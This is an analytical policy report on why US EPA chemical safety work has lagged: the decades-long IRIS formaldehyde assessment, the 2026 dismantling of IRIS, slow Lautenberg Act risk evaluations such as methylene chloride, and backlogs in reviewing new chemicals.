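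EPA began to redraft the formaldehyde assessment in 2012 and finished in 2017. It suspended the work in 2018, when the draft was ready for public comment, and didn't resume until 2021. The version it released in April 2022 ran to 2,040 pages with appendices and an overview, although the 2011 committee had asked EPA to cut the text substantially. Another Academies committee reviewed this draft and recommended further improvements in August 2023. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, argued in its *ACC Formaldehyde Panel Letter to EPA Administrator Regan on IRIS Assessment* that EPA should not finalise the assessment because the agency had failed to deal with important comments from both the 2011 and 2023 reviews.

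EPA published the final formaldehyde assessment in August 2024, 27 years after starting it. The assessment concluded that inhaling formaldehyde can cause two cancers of the nose and upper throat as well as myeloid leukaemia. AIHA's *EPA Releases Toxicological Review of Formaldehyde* (2024) gives the reference concentration as 7 micrograms per cubic metre. EPA kept the thresholds from its 2022 draft, according to E&E News' *EPA doubles down on link between formaldehyde and cancer*.

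Other scientific bodies reached similar conclusions much earlier. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen in 2004 and concluded in 2009 that it also causes leukaemia. Its job was easier because it judges only whether a substance causes cancer and doesn't estimate the risk at each dose. But EPA's assessment was also on hold for at least six of the 27 years, first to wait for the updated study and then after the suspension in 2018.

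### What caused the delays

A shortage of staff explains some of the delays. The manager of the chloroform assessment retired in late 2004 and EPA didn't appoint another until early 2007, although EPA's air office had ranked the chemical among its most urgent needs. But EPA increased the programme's staff nearly fivefold between 2000 and 2007, and its budget from $1.7 million to $9.6 million. The larger staff wrote more drafts, and EPA sent 32 of them to OMB in 2006 and 2007. It finished only four assessments in those two years, so the hiring had mostly increased the number of drafts waiting for review.

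OMB and the agencies it consulted were responsible for part of that backlog. By December 2007, 16 drafts had passed the first OMB review, and 12 of those reviews had taken six months or more. OMB also told EPA to abandon five other drafts without explaining why. Agencies that might have to pay for cleanups could object in private, which made it hard for outsiders to tell a scientific objection from a financial one. EPA officials told GAO that some of the comments were valuable, but that others dealt with wording and layout.

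Output rose to nine assessments a year after EPA regained control from OMB in 2009, but only briefly, which suggests that OMB's control was not the main problem. EPA also faced pressure from outside the agencies and companies that wanted weaker limits. In 2007 it was ready to publish a new value for dibutyl phthalate, a chemical in nail polish and toys, that would have allowed more exposure than the old one. It suspended the work after questions from Congress and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

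EPA also lost years by waiting for more certainty. It began to assess the military explosive RDX in 2000 but made little progress until 2007, because it had agreed to wait for research funded by the Defense Department. It held back its draft on the dry-cleaning solvent tetrachloroethylene for almost two years while a senior official asked for more uncertainty analysis, for which EPA had no guidelines. In 2006 the National Academies advised EPA to finish its assessment of trichloroethylene, an industrial degreaser, with the data it had. They said further research would make the estimates more precise but wasn't needed for a credible assessment. EPA was still redrafting the assessment two years later.

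Adopting better methods also took time, because staff had to learn to use computer models of how chemicals move through the body and then to apply systematic review. Some later improvements sped up the work. In 2019 GAO compared two searches of the scientific literature. Contractors working by hand had taken more than 200 hours to screen and catalogue 1,200 studies, while EPA staff using machine-learning software screened almost 5,500 articles in about 30 hours. IRIS had also begun to limit some assessments to the question an office had asked, and it updated its acrolein assessment this way in about four months. But staff couldn't publish that update after EPA's leaders stopped releases in June 2018.

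GAO thought the most general problem was that each delay caused more work. While a draft waited, researchers published new studies and EPA adopted new guidelines, so staff had to search the literature again, revise the analysis and repeat the reviews. Managers also left, and the nitrobenzene assessment had at least four in succession. GAO warned in 2009 that an assessment lasting more than two years could need substantial rework, which would delay it further.

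Many different causes could delay IRIS assessments because no law required EPA to produce them, let alone by a set date. OMB, Congress and EPA's own leaders could each halt an assessment, but no one had to make sure it was finished. In the meantime, the old toxicity value stayed in use, or there was none at all, and an agency or company that expected a stricter limit could benefit from the delay.

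### The end of the central programme

The IRIS office lost most of its staff in 2025. The news organisation ProPublica identified 55 scientists who had worked on recent assessments and reported that only eight were still there. In February 2026, EPA abolished the research office that had housed IRIS, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026). In his memo that April, Fotouhi assigned toxicity assessments to the offices that write regulations. The old assessments would stay online with a disclaimer, and he told offices that had used them to review whether they needed to change anything.

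Fotouhi's scientific complaint was that IRIS made a cautious assumption at every step, and that these assumptions multiplied. If each of four steps overstated the danger threefold, the final estimate would overstate it 81-fold. His example was ethylene oxide, which hospitals and manufacturers rely on to sterilise medical equipment. In 2016 IRIS scientists concluded that it was a more potent carcinogen than EPA had thought. Lawsuits followed in communities near plants that used the gas, and the Biden administration tightened the rules on it.

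Fotouhi cited critics who say that the IRIS value for ethylene oxide is at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the body. This comparison doesn't prove that the value is wrong, because an IRIS cancer value estimates the extra risk from outside exposure, on top of whatever the body makes. But it does suggest that such a small extra risk would be very hard to confirm. The National Research Council had raised a similar difficulty with formaldehyde. EPA has quantified a much smaller possible error, estimating that two choices in the 2016 calculation may together have overstated the danger by a factor of up to five.

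He also argued that a single set of values suited none of EPA's laws very well. Regulatory offices had to spend extra time fitting IRIS numbers to their own legal standards, which sometimes delayed rules meant to protect people.

Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and EPA, told ProPublica that anyone who wanted to ignore a permit or regulation could now point to the memo. EPA replied that no one could ignore its rules and that any changes would go through a public process. Maria Doa of the Environmental Defense Fund, who worked on chemicals at EPA for more than 20 years, said the agency had adopted the industry's talking points. Fotouhi had represented Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide, in private practice. EPA said he had complied with all its ethics rules.

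Critics also point to an assessment that EPA has not released. In April 2025, IRIS scientists finished a report on PFNA, a long-lasting chemical in the drinking water of about 26 million people. They found that it lowers birth weight and, based on animal studies, probably damages the liver and the male reproductive system. In May, EPA announced that it would rescind its drinking water limit for PFNA. Asked about the report later that year, a spokesperson said EPA would publish it when it was final but did not say what remained to be done. EPA still had not published it when Fotouhi wrote his memo, a year after the scientists finished.

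Fotouhi expects the regulatory offices to work faster than IRIS did. They may, since some have legal deadlines and they can limit an assessment to what a particular rule needs. But ProPublica reported that once IRIS had moved to the research office, EPA kept it separate from these offices to shield its science from industry influence. EPA had also centralised the work partly because different offices were producing inconsistent assessments.

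## Did the 2016 reform clear the backlog of existing chemicals?

In June 2016 Congress required EPA to finish assessing chemicals by set dates, which it had never required for IRIS. The requirement was part of the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which rewrote much of TSCA and passed with support from both parties. Many chemical companies wanted it too. Bergeson and Engler explain that California, Washington and other states had begun to write their own chemical rules, and businesses hoped for a single national standard.

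By May 2026, almost ten years after the reform, EPA had finished evaluating 22 chemicals and issued final rules on five of them. Opponents challenged all five rules in court, and in September they defeated one.

### What Congress changed

Under the 1976 Act, EPA could leave an existing chemical alone indefinitely. The Lautenberg Act required it to sort these chemicals through a quick screen called prioritization. EPA must carry out a full risk evaluation of any chemical it labels "high priority". It can set "low priority" chemicals aside for now, as it did with 20 chemicals in February 2020.

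The Act also set a minimum workload. EPA had to begin ten evaluations by December 2016 and another 20 by December 2019. Each time it finishes one, it must choose at least one more high-priority chemical, so it always has evaluations to do. Companies can also request evaluations, as they did for DINP, but EPA doesn't have to start another when it finishes one of those.

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) describes the timetable. EPA has six months to publish the scope of an evaluation, which lists the uses, exposures and groups of people it will examine. It has three years to finish the evaluation and can take six more months if needed. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within a year and issue the final rule within two. EPA can extend some of these deadlines, but on the normal timetable a harmful chemical goes from selection to final rule in about five and a half years.

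Congress also deleted the words "least burdensome", which a court had relied on in 1991 to overturn EPA's asbestos ban. EPA now decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering costs. If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical enough that it no longer presents that risk. EPA still considers costs when choosing among restrictions, but it no longer has to prove that every milder one would fail.

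Finally, the Act let EPA order companies to test chemicals without first writing a rule. EPA was slow to use this power. In January 2021, four and a half years after the Act passed, it issued its first orders for chemicals under evaluation, covering nine chemicals. It also planned 24 orders for PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOS and PFNA. It issued the first of these in June 2022 and two more in 2023.

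Companies sued over several test orders and, by Bergeson and Engler's account, largely won. In one case a court threw out an order because EPA had not shown that it properly assessed the existing information before asking for animal tests. JD Supra's *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order* notes that EPA had covered some of the missing points in its brief and in non-public documents, but the judges could not count either as evidence. EPA can now avoid the slow rulemaking of the old section 4, but it still has to justify each order in detail. As of mid-2026 it had not issued a test order since October 2024, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

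### Methylene chloride, 2016 to 2026

Methylene chloride is a solvent that evaporates quickly and dissolves paint, grease and glue. Its fumes can make people dizzy or unconscious and have killed workers who were stripping bathtubs in small rooms. In December 2016, EPA chose it as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate, and it was the first of them that EPA finished evaluating.

| Step | Legal deadline | Date completed |
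|---|---|---|
| Scope of the evaluation | June 2017 | June 2017 |
| Final evaluation | June 2020 | June 2020 |
| Proposed rule | June 2021 | May 2023 |
| Final rule | June 2022 | May 2024 |

EPA identified 53 "conditions of use" for the chemical, such as making it, degreasing metal with it or throwing it away. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, reports that the 2020 evaluation found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them and none in the other six.

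During this work, EPA banned retailers from selling methylene chloride paint removers to consumers. The Second Circuit upheld the ban in *Labor Council v. EPA* (2021). The judges called it a reasonable way to ensure the risks to consumers were no longer present, which suggests that the new wording made a ban easier to defend.

The evaluation itself did not last. In July 2021 the Ninth Circuit told EPA to reconsider its finding that some uses posed no unreasonable risk, as Mealey's (2021) reported. By then EPA, under a new administration, had already decided to revise all of the first ten evaluations. According to GAO, it made three main changes:

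- It would consider pollution of air and water near factories, which it had partly left to other environmental laws.
- It would stop assuming that workers always had protective equipment and used it properly.
- It would issue one finding of unreasonable risk for the "whole chemical", where it had previously issued one for each use.

EPA published its revised finding on methylene chloride in November 2022 and its final rule in May 2024. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, writes that the rule banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. The rule limited workers' average exposure to 2 parts per million over eight hours and 16 parts per million over 15 minutes. The corresponding Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits were 25 and 125.

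Chemical users sued because they thought the rule went too far, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued because it wanted a stricter one. The case went to the Fifth Circuit, which had also heard the asbestos case in 1991. In May 2025, three weeks before the hearing, EPA told the court that it would no longer defend two of the legal positions behind the rule (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). It still defended most of the rest. At the hearing, one judge called the rule "very, very, very stringent" (Borst, *Judges grill Trump admin over 'blurry' defense of toxics rule*, 2025).

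On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the court unanimously struck down the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk, and sent the matter back to EPA. The court wrote that "errors of law occurred and substantial evidence did not support EPA's decision". It also rejected the Sierra Club's petition.

According to Jones, the main legal error was making a single risk finding for the whole chemical. The judges read TSCA as requiring EPA to evaluate each condition of use, and to restrict a use only as far as necessary to remove the unreasonable risk it found there. A whole-chemical finding could lead EPA to ban a use it had never shown to be dangerous.

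The court also rejected EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, because EPA had too little evidence for it and the assumption conflicted with past practice and OSHA's standards. EPA had told GAO that OSHA's standards don't cover the self-employed, that some employers break them and that they may not protect workers well enough. But these reasons for caution show only that some workers go without protection. EPA had previously assumed that everyone wore the equipment, and neither assumption required it to find out how many workers wear respirators in each kind of work.

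EPA also had not adequately explained why its exposure limits had to be so much lower than OSHA's. A large difference can be justified, because OSHA must consider what employers can feasibly achieve, while EPA must ignore costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. But the ruling requires EPA to support its stricter limit with evidence for the particular uses it covers.

Congress had kept the 1976 Act's strict "substantial evidence" test. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) concludes from the ruling that EPA cannot play down or dismiss information in its own record without a robust justification. TSCA also requires the use of the best available science, and the judges found that the analysis of methylene chloride did not meet that requirement.

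EPA may be able to save much of the rule. In 2020 it examined the uses one by one and found 47 of them dangerous, when it generally assumed that workers were protected. But the court also criticized how EPA had assessed the risks, so the agency probably can't just reissue the old findings. Nearly ten years after selecting methylene chloride, EPA has to redo part of the evaluation.

### The count after ten years

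EPA had finished 22 final evaluations by May 2026, covering the first ten chemicals, ten of the next 20, and two that companies had requested. Bergeson and Engler counted 15 in an article published in spring 2026, which left out the seven that EPA finished between December 2025 and May 2026. Bergeson & Campbell, Bergeson's law firm, counted 38 chemicals at any stage of evaluation, so 16 were still unfinished.

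EPA completed the first ten of these evaluations between June 2020 and January 2021. It completed no others until September 2024, then finished the remaining 12 in the following 20 months.

None of the 22 was strictly on time. Methylene chloride was closest at four days late, which GAO counted as meeting the deadline. The next 20 chemicals were due by June 2023 at the latest, but EPA finished the first of them 15 months after that.

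Still, the deadlines had an effect, because people could sue over them. Campaigners sued EPA in 2023, and the agency agreed to a schedule that the court now enforces. The schedule called for 11 final evaluations in 2026. By mid-year EPA had finished one. The other ten, including three it had published in draft, are due by 31 December. Beveridge & Diamond point out that EPA has asked for extensions before. If it meets this deadline, it will have evaluated 32 chemicals in ten and a half years, or about three a year.

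EPA's rules are further behind than its evaluations. The other four final rules cover chrysotile asbestos (the only kind that companies still import), the degreaser trichloroethylene, the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene, and carbon tetrachloride, which companies use to make other chemicals. In mid-2026 all four were being litigated, and EPA was reconsidering parts of the last three. In July it postponed deadlines for protecting workers from two chemicals to give companies more time to install air monitors and safety devices (Borst, 2026, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*).

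EPA had proposed rules for three more chemicals and planned to finalize them in July and August 2026. It still had to propose rules for 14 others, including HBCD, a group of flame retardants it had finished evaluating in September 2020. Its proposal for DINP was due in January 2026, but by mid-2026 EPA had moved the planned date to November.

### Staff shortages and changes of policy

EPA told GAO that it missed its deadlines mainly because it lacked money and staff. Its requests to Congress for money to carry out TSCA stayed roughly level from 2016 to 2022, although the Lautenberg Act had greatly increased its work. The office that evaluates chemicals had the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff in July 2018 and 305 in fiscal year 2022. It estimated that it needed 374.

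That estimate, a shortfall of less than a fifth, was out of date by the time GAO reported. For fiscal year 2023 EPA asked for $124 million, up from $75.5 million, and for 532 full-time posts. The staffing figures don't cover exactly the same employees, but they suggest that the real shortage was much larger than 69 people, which seems too small to explain delays of several years. New staff also needed a lot of training, and the people who trained them had their own evaluations to finish.

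GAO blamed poor planning as well. EPA had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping the scientists it needed. Congress had let EPA hire up to 25 people outside the normal civil service rules, but the agency hired none that way in fiscal year 2022 because it had not finished the paperwork. EPA accepted GAO's recommendation to plan better, but replied that funding had mattered more.

Policy changes also caused delays. Officials told GAO that reopening the first ten evaluations had helped to delay the rules based on them. They defended the decision partly by saying that the original versions might have lost in court, causing further delay. They had reason to worry, because the Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2019 that EPA could not ignore "legacy" uses of a chemical, such as asbestos insulation already in buildings. EPA therefore had to do a second asbestos evaluation. It finished that evaluation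 in December 2024 and plans to propose a rule by June 2027.

But among the main reasons EPA lost *East Fork* were two changes it had made to avoid losing lawsuits: the whole-chemical finding and the new assumption about protective equipment. The Lautenberg Act requires EPA to evaluate a chemical "under the conditions of use" but doesn't say how to combine the results. Each administration has read the law differently, and EPA has had to redo work after each change.

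EPA is changing its procedures again. A 2024 rule required the whole-chemical approach and barred EPA from assuming that workers wear protective equipment. In September 2025 EPA proposed to reverse both positions. Under the proposal, it would consider evidence on how workers actually use such equipment, according to JD Supra's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene*. It could also leave out uses and exposures it thinks unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, as Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) explains. EPA planned to finalize the rule in April 2026 but later moved the date to July.

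### Would it really take 10,000 years?

The Lautenberg Act specifies how many evaluations EPA must have under way and how long each may take. Together these determine how many it should finish:

evaluations finished per year = evaluations under way ÷ years that each one takes

With 20 evaluations under way and three and a half years for each, EPA should finish about 5.7 a year. But evaluations of ten of the 20 chemicals it started on in December 2019 have taken between about four years and nine months and six years and five months. At six years each, EPA would finish only 3.3 a year with 20 under way. Over the decade it has averaged about 2.2.

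| Chemicals to evaluate | At 5.7 a year | At 2.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 62,000 that the 1976 Act left unreviewed | 10,900 years | 28,000 years |
| 42,000 in active use in 2022 | 7,400 years | 19,000 years |
| 90 on EPA's 2014 priority list | 16 years | 41 years |

The figures in the first row are arithmetically correct but are a poor measure of the danger to the public. GAO reports that EPA's inventory had grown to more than 86,000 chemicals by February 2022, but that fewer than half were active. Some of the active ones are closely related to chemicals EPA has already studied. No one proposed giving all of them a five-year evaluation, and EPA prioritizes chemicals so that it doesn't have to.

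In 2014, EPA had updated its "Work Plan", a list of 90 chemicals it considered most in need of assessment. It had scored chemicals on how harmful they were, how much of them reached people and the environment, and how long they lasted there. The first ten chemicals EPA evaluated under the 2016 Lautenberg Act all came from this list, and the Act required EPA to take at least half of its later high-priority chemicals from it.

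Before December 2025, EPA had completed about 1.6 evaluations a year, and at that pace 90 chemicals would take 57 years. Seven more evaluations over the next six months raised the average, which cut the estimate to 41 years. Some of the 90 are already finished, but even if all 22 completed evaluations were of chemicals on the list, 68 would remain. Those would take 31 years at the new average pace and 12 at the legal pace. Both times would double if EPA took half of its chemicals from outside the list, as the Act allows.

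Clearing the backlog of the most worrying chemicals would therefore take decades, though a faster EPA could do it within a working lifetime. But EPA could give a high score only to chemicals that someone had studied, and most industrial chemicals had little or no public data. A harmful chemical that no one had tested would probably have stayed off the list of 90. EPA can't say how many chemicals of similar concern are among the remaining thousands.

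### "When it passes, stop"

In 2026 EPA began to do less work on each evaluation. The change became public in June, when Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a watchdog group, released an internal EPA training video. In it, chemicals office staff explain the new approach to about 80 colleagues. *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) reports that Anna Lowit, the office's senior science adviser, told them to study a chemical "until the answer is affirmative" and, "when it passes, stop".

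There is a good case for starting with a rough calculation that deliberately overstates exposure, as assessors in many fields do. For DINP, EPA wanted a margin of exposure of at least 30. If the exaggerated estimate gives a margin of 100, a more accurate one will only give a larger margin. Months of extra work would not change the conclusion, and staff could use the time to study a use of the chemical that fails the first check. The Trump administration has promised faster reviews, and EPA clearly needs them after missing so many deadlines.

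Critics fear that the new approach will sacrifice public safety and sound science for speed. The seriousness of this problem depends on whether the first calculation is cautious. If it leaves out a source of exposure, or assumes that workers wear respirators when many don't, a harmful use can pass. Assessors stop once a use passes, so they are unlikely to discover the mistake.

The instruction to continue "until the answer is affirmative" raises a further problem if staff follow it literally. They would re-examine a use that failed but never one that passed, so later work could correct false alarms but not false reassurance. Suppose that each round of analysis has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a harmful use, and that the errors in each round are independent. After up to three rounds, the chance that the use has passed at some point is:

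1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27 per cent

The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because the errors would not be fully independent and a careful second round should be more accurate than a rough first one. EPA could also reduce the danger by re-examining a random sample of the uses that passed.

A court may also overturn a quick pass. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on EPA's 2024 rule for decaBDE, a flame retardant regulated under a separate part of TSCA for chemicals that persist and build up in living things. The Yurok Tribe had sued because the rule left out several routes by which decaBDE reaches the environment, including waste water and sewage sludge spread on land. Beveridge & Diamond report that the judges sent the rule back because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving those routes out. That part of TSCA is stricter about low exposures than the part that governs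 risk evaluations, so EPA may have more freedom to stop early in an evaluation, but it will still need enough evidence to defend the decision.

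## What happened when new chemicals had to wait for a decision?

Before the reform of 22 June 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if EPA did not act within the review period. Since then, it has had to wait for EPA to make a formal finding about the chemical's risk, even if EPA misses its deadline.

### From a clock to a finding

Before the reform, EPA made formal findings on about 20 per cent of new chemicals and "dropped" the rest from review, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Michal Freedhoff, who helped to negotiate the 2016 law and later ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, testified in March 2026 that EPA sometimes dropped a chemical because it was reasonably confident the chemical was safe, and sometimes because the 90-day review period ran out (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing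 to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026).

EPA estimates that having to make a finding on every chemical increased its workload about fivefold. The law took effect the day the president signed it, so EPA had no time to prepare. Several hundred chemicals were then under review, as EPA (2016) reported that October.

EPA can reach one of five findings:

| EPA's finding | What EPA does | Can the company start production? |
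|---|---|---|
| Not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publishes the finding | Yes |
| May present an unreasonable risk | Issues an order | Within the order's limits, or only after testing |
| Too little information to judge | Issues an order | Within the order's limits, or only after testing |
| Large-scale production with substantial release or exposure | Issues an order | Within the order's limits |
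| Presents an unreasonable risk | Issues an order or a rule | Within its limits, or not at all |

An order can require protective equipment, warning labels, limits on releases to water, or further tests. It binds only the company that sent the notice, so EPA usually extends the limits to other companies through a significant new use rule.

By April 2025, EPA had completed 2,267 notices under the new law. It allowed 777 of the chemicals or new uses without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and it blocked 23. Companies withdrew the other 466 notices. A federal court has overturned nine of the 23 orders that blocked production.

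### Slower decisions and more restrictions

Bergeson and Engler calculate that EPA made an average of 185 decisions a year on premanufacture notices from 2017 to 2024, compared with over 700 a year before 2016. They put the average review at just over 500 days and say the share of new chemicals EPA restricted rose from about 24 per cent to 85 per cent.

The comparison with 700 is a little unfair to EPA. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists only 568 to 659 notices a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2015, so the higher figure must come from earlier years. EPA also dropped most of those older cases without a formal finding. If it made formal findings on a fifth of some 617 notices a year, that was only about 120 findings, fewer than it has averaged since. But a company could sell its chemical after a dropped case just as it could after a formal approval, and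 companies now wait much longer to start selling.

The average of 185 also obscures a second slowdown. A table in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (Engler, 2026) shows about 265 findings a year from 2017 to 2020, 107 a year from 2021 to 2024, and 89 in 2025. Congress had not changed the law again, so the 2016 reform can't be the whole explanation.

The restriction figures depend on what counts as a restriction. By EPA's count, it restricted or blocked the chemical in 57 per cent of the cases it decided. Engler's figure of 85 per cent probably also includes chemicals that EPA found "not likely" to be a risk but still covered with a significant new use rule. His lower figure for the years before 2016 seems about right, since in fiscal years 2013 to 2015 EPA issued orders or new use rules for roughly a quarter as many chemicals as companies submitted.

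On 28 May 2026, 416 of 453 pending cases were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting for more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). EPA made findings on 89 premanufacture notices in 2025, and companies withdrew 27. At that combined pace, clearing the 453 cases would take nearly four years.

EPA has done better with chemicals that companies make in amounts of 10,000 kilograms a year or less. Makers of these can apply for an exemption, and EPA is supposed to decide within 30 days. In August 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it had gone from completing 15 risk assessments a month for these applications to completing 53.

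### Why companies send fewer notices

Companies filed 416 premanufacture notices with EPA in fiscal year 2017, the first full year under the new law, and only 167 in 2024. Engler, a former EPA chemist who now advises companies and speaks for an industry coalition, told senators that many companies had given up on the American market. They launch their chemicals in other countries instead, he said, even in the European Union, where REACH requires more testing.

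A fee increase probably also explains part of the fall. Notices dropped most sharply between fiscal years 2018 and 2019, from 371 to 178. EPA raised its fee from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, the first month of fiscal year 2019, as the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023) points out. The higher fee would hardly stop a company with a promising product, but it might discourage one from sending a notice for a chemical it may never make. Such notices used to be common. Between 1979 and mid-2016, companies sent about 40,000 notices but reported starting production only about 14,000 times.

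The fee can't explain the earlier decline, from about 617 notices a year to 371, which fits the industry's account better.

Production starts are a better guide to how many chemicals reach the market. EPA counted about 400 a year from 2010 to 2014 and 124 in 2024, though the number had already fallen to 267 in fiscal year 2015, before the reform. Engler told the Senate there were 42 in 2025, which looks low because EPA had counted 63 in the six months to March of that year.

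Fewer new chemicals are entering American commerce, but these figures don't measure what the country has lost. A notice that was never filed might have been for a safer solvent, or for a harmful chemical that its maker dropped because it expected EPA to restrict it. Measuring how much production has moved abroad would require tracing the same chemicals through other countries' registers. The evidence at the hearing consisted of individual cases. Senator Cramer, for instance, described a company that labels its newest products "non-TSCA" because it develops them for every market except the United States.

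EPA received fewer notices, but the number of reviews it completed fell even further. From fiscal year 2021 to 2023, it received 666 notices of all kinds and completed reviews of 476, so the queue grew by about 190.

### Who causes the delays?

The American Chemistry Council sees the queue mainly as a threat to the country's ability to compete. Companies build plants and sign supply contracts assuming EPA will decide on time, and their money earns nothing while they wait. Engler told senators that one client went into liquidation during an EPA review that lasted several years.

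The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) replies that Congress deliberately put the safety finding ahead of the clock. If EPA misses the deadline, the law's only penalty is that it must refund the company's fee. EDF's *Myths and Facts on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* also blames companies for most of the delays. EDF examined the 278 cases that had been held up for more than a year as of April 2025, and concluded that every one was waiting for the company to do something:

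| What the case was waiting for | Cases |
|---|---|
| The company was disputing EPA's risk assessment | 78 |
| The company had not signed EPA's order | 75 |
| The company and EPA were negotiating the order's terms | 75 |
| The company had to take some other action | 50 |

In its own count from almost the same day, EPA attributed much less of the queue to companies. It listed 136 of its 427 pending notices, about a third, as waiting for companies to provide information or sign an order, and the other 291 as its own work. EDF evidently counted disputes and negotiations as the company's delay. That is questionable, because either side can end a dispute by giving way, and EPA may be the one that is wrong. But it does seem fair to hold companies responsible for missing information and unsigned orders.

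Late information also adds to EPA's work. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the agency finished 178 first assessments of notices and exemption requests, and 80 revisions or additions to earlier assessments. EDF says companies often hold back basic facts, such as how many workers will handle a chemical, until EPA has found a possible risk. Engler agrees that poor submissions cause some of the delays, but says thorough ones are delayed too.

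He also says EPA's policy gives companies a reason to send less data. By his account, EPA restricts any chemical it doesn't rate as a low hazard to both health and the environment, however much testing the company has done. Tests are expensive and rarely change the outcome, so companies skip them. If he is right, the policy is partly responsible for the submissions with little data that EDF complains about.

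GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found weak management at EPA as well. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, too few to represent the whole industry, and 16 reported delays. Twelve wanted clearer instructions on the process or what to submit. One complained that EPA's guidance on genetically modified microbes dated from 1997, and another had spent six weeks dealing with errors in EPA's online system before the review could begin. However, 14 of the 19 had not asked for the optional meeting at which EPA helps companies prepare a notice.

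GAO then compared EPA's new chemicals office with 13 standard practices for running a federal programme. The office did not follow seven of them, including every practice that involves collecting and using evidence on its performance. This makes it harder for EPA to work out why its reviews are late. EPA agreed to improve but warned that it could do little without more money. In February 2026, GAO noted that the office had still not finished the strategic plan it drafted in August 2024.

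Engler doubts that money is the main problem, because the number of findings changed little after Congress raised the budget in fiscal year 2023. Findings rose from 101 in 2023 to 144 in 2024, but then fell to 89. EPA has also lost staff. Freedhoff told senators that about a quarter had left in a year, including a third of the lawyers who worked on chemical safety.

### How the rules favour old chemicals

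While a possibly safer substitute waits for EPA's finding, the old chemical stays on sale, usually without any review. Six of the 19 manufacturers told GAO that the process gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage.

The advantage can continue after EPA allows the new chemical. Engler gave the example of a biodegradable laundry ingredient made from plants or other biological material. EPA's only concern was that it might harm aquatic life, although it was less toxic than other ingredients of its kind. EPA found no risk in its worst-case calculation. The known processing site would have had to mix in seven times the company's entire annual output to exceed the level that worried EPA. EPA restricted the ingredient anyway because it could not rule out someone exceeding that level in the future.

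The company could easily have met such limits, but its customers would have had to keep records to prove that they did too. Engler says missing records can bring fines of nearly $50,000 a day, even if no one was harmed. Buyers can avoid that risk by staying with an older, unrestricted ingredient. The incentive he describes is real, although Engler works for companies that want looser rules and EPA did not give its side of this case at the hearing.

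EPA can't rely on a company's claim that a substitute is safer, though. Tonko (2026), a House Democrat, gave the example of GenX, a type of PFAS that was supposed to be a safer alternative but turned out to be dangerous too. EDF blames the old 90-day clock for letting PFAS onto the market. The harm the queue does therefore depends on how many of the waiting chemicals are safer than the ones they would replace, which no one knows until EPA has reviewed them.

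EPA could reduce the bias while still reviewing every new chemical before approving it. It could review likely substitutes first and compare each with the product it would replace. It could also put similar limits on the older chemical, but that can take many years.

### The 2026 drafts and the fees

Both houses of Congress considered changes in early 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's draft bill, *To amend the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), would give priority to a chemical if its maker reasonably believes it would reduce risk by replacing an existing one. EPA's head would have to explain each missed deadline in writing. The bill would also let EPA exempt a chemical from review if another developed country had approved it for the same uses.

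The most disputed change concerns how sure EPA must be before it restricts a new chemical. EPA can now act if the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, but under the House draft that risk would have to be "more likely than not" to occur. Senator Padilla objected that the same wording in the Senate's draft would stop EPA from restricting a chemical with a 45 per cent chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler answered that EPA is now too strict and wants something like 99 per cent confidence that a chemical is safe. He may be right, but a threshold of 50 per cent seems much too high for a harm as serious as cancer. EPA would also find it hard to show that harm is likely from a new chemical that has hardly been tested.

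The Senate draft deals mainly with new chemicals. According to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”*, it would create four tiers of review, so that EPA could spend less time on familiar types of chemical and more on novel ones. Companies could also get a faster review by paying EPA-accredited outside assessors to certify a chemical before they submit it. This would add capacity without more government staff, but the assessors would depend on chemical companies for their income, so EPA would need to check their work. Freedhoff warned that EPA would have to set up most of the new arrangements within a year, which would take staff away from reviewing chemicals already waiting for a decision.

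Another part of the Senate draft would speed up reviews of chemicals for making semiconductors. The industry says it uses them in tiny amounts and in closed systems. But a quick approval can still be challenged in court. In August 2026, two campaign groups sued EPA for approving two new semiconductor chemicals (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

Padilla and Freedhoff feared that the Senate draft would bring back the old default, letting companies start production when EPA missed a deadline. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* disputes this. The firm reads the draft as allowing this only under its "stewardship pathway", in which a company assesses its own chemical by EPA's methods and accepts enforceable limits on its use.

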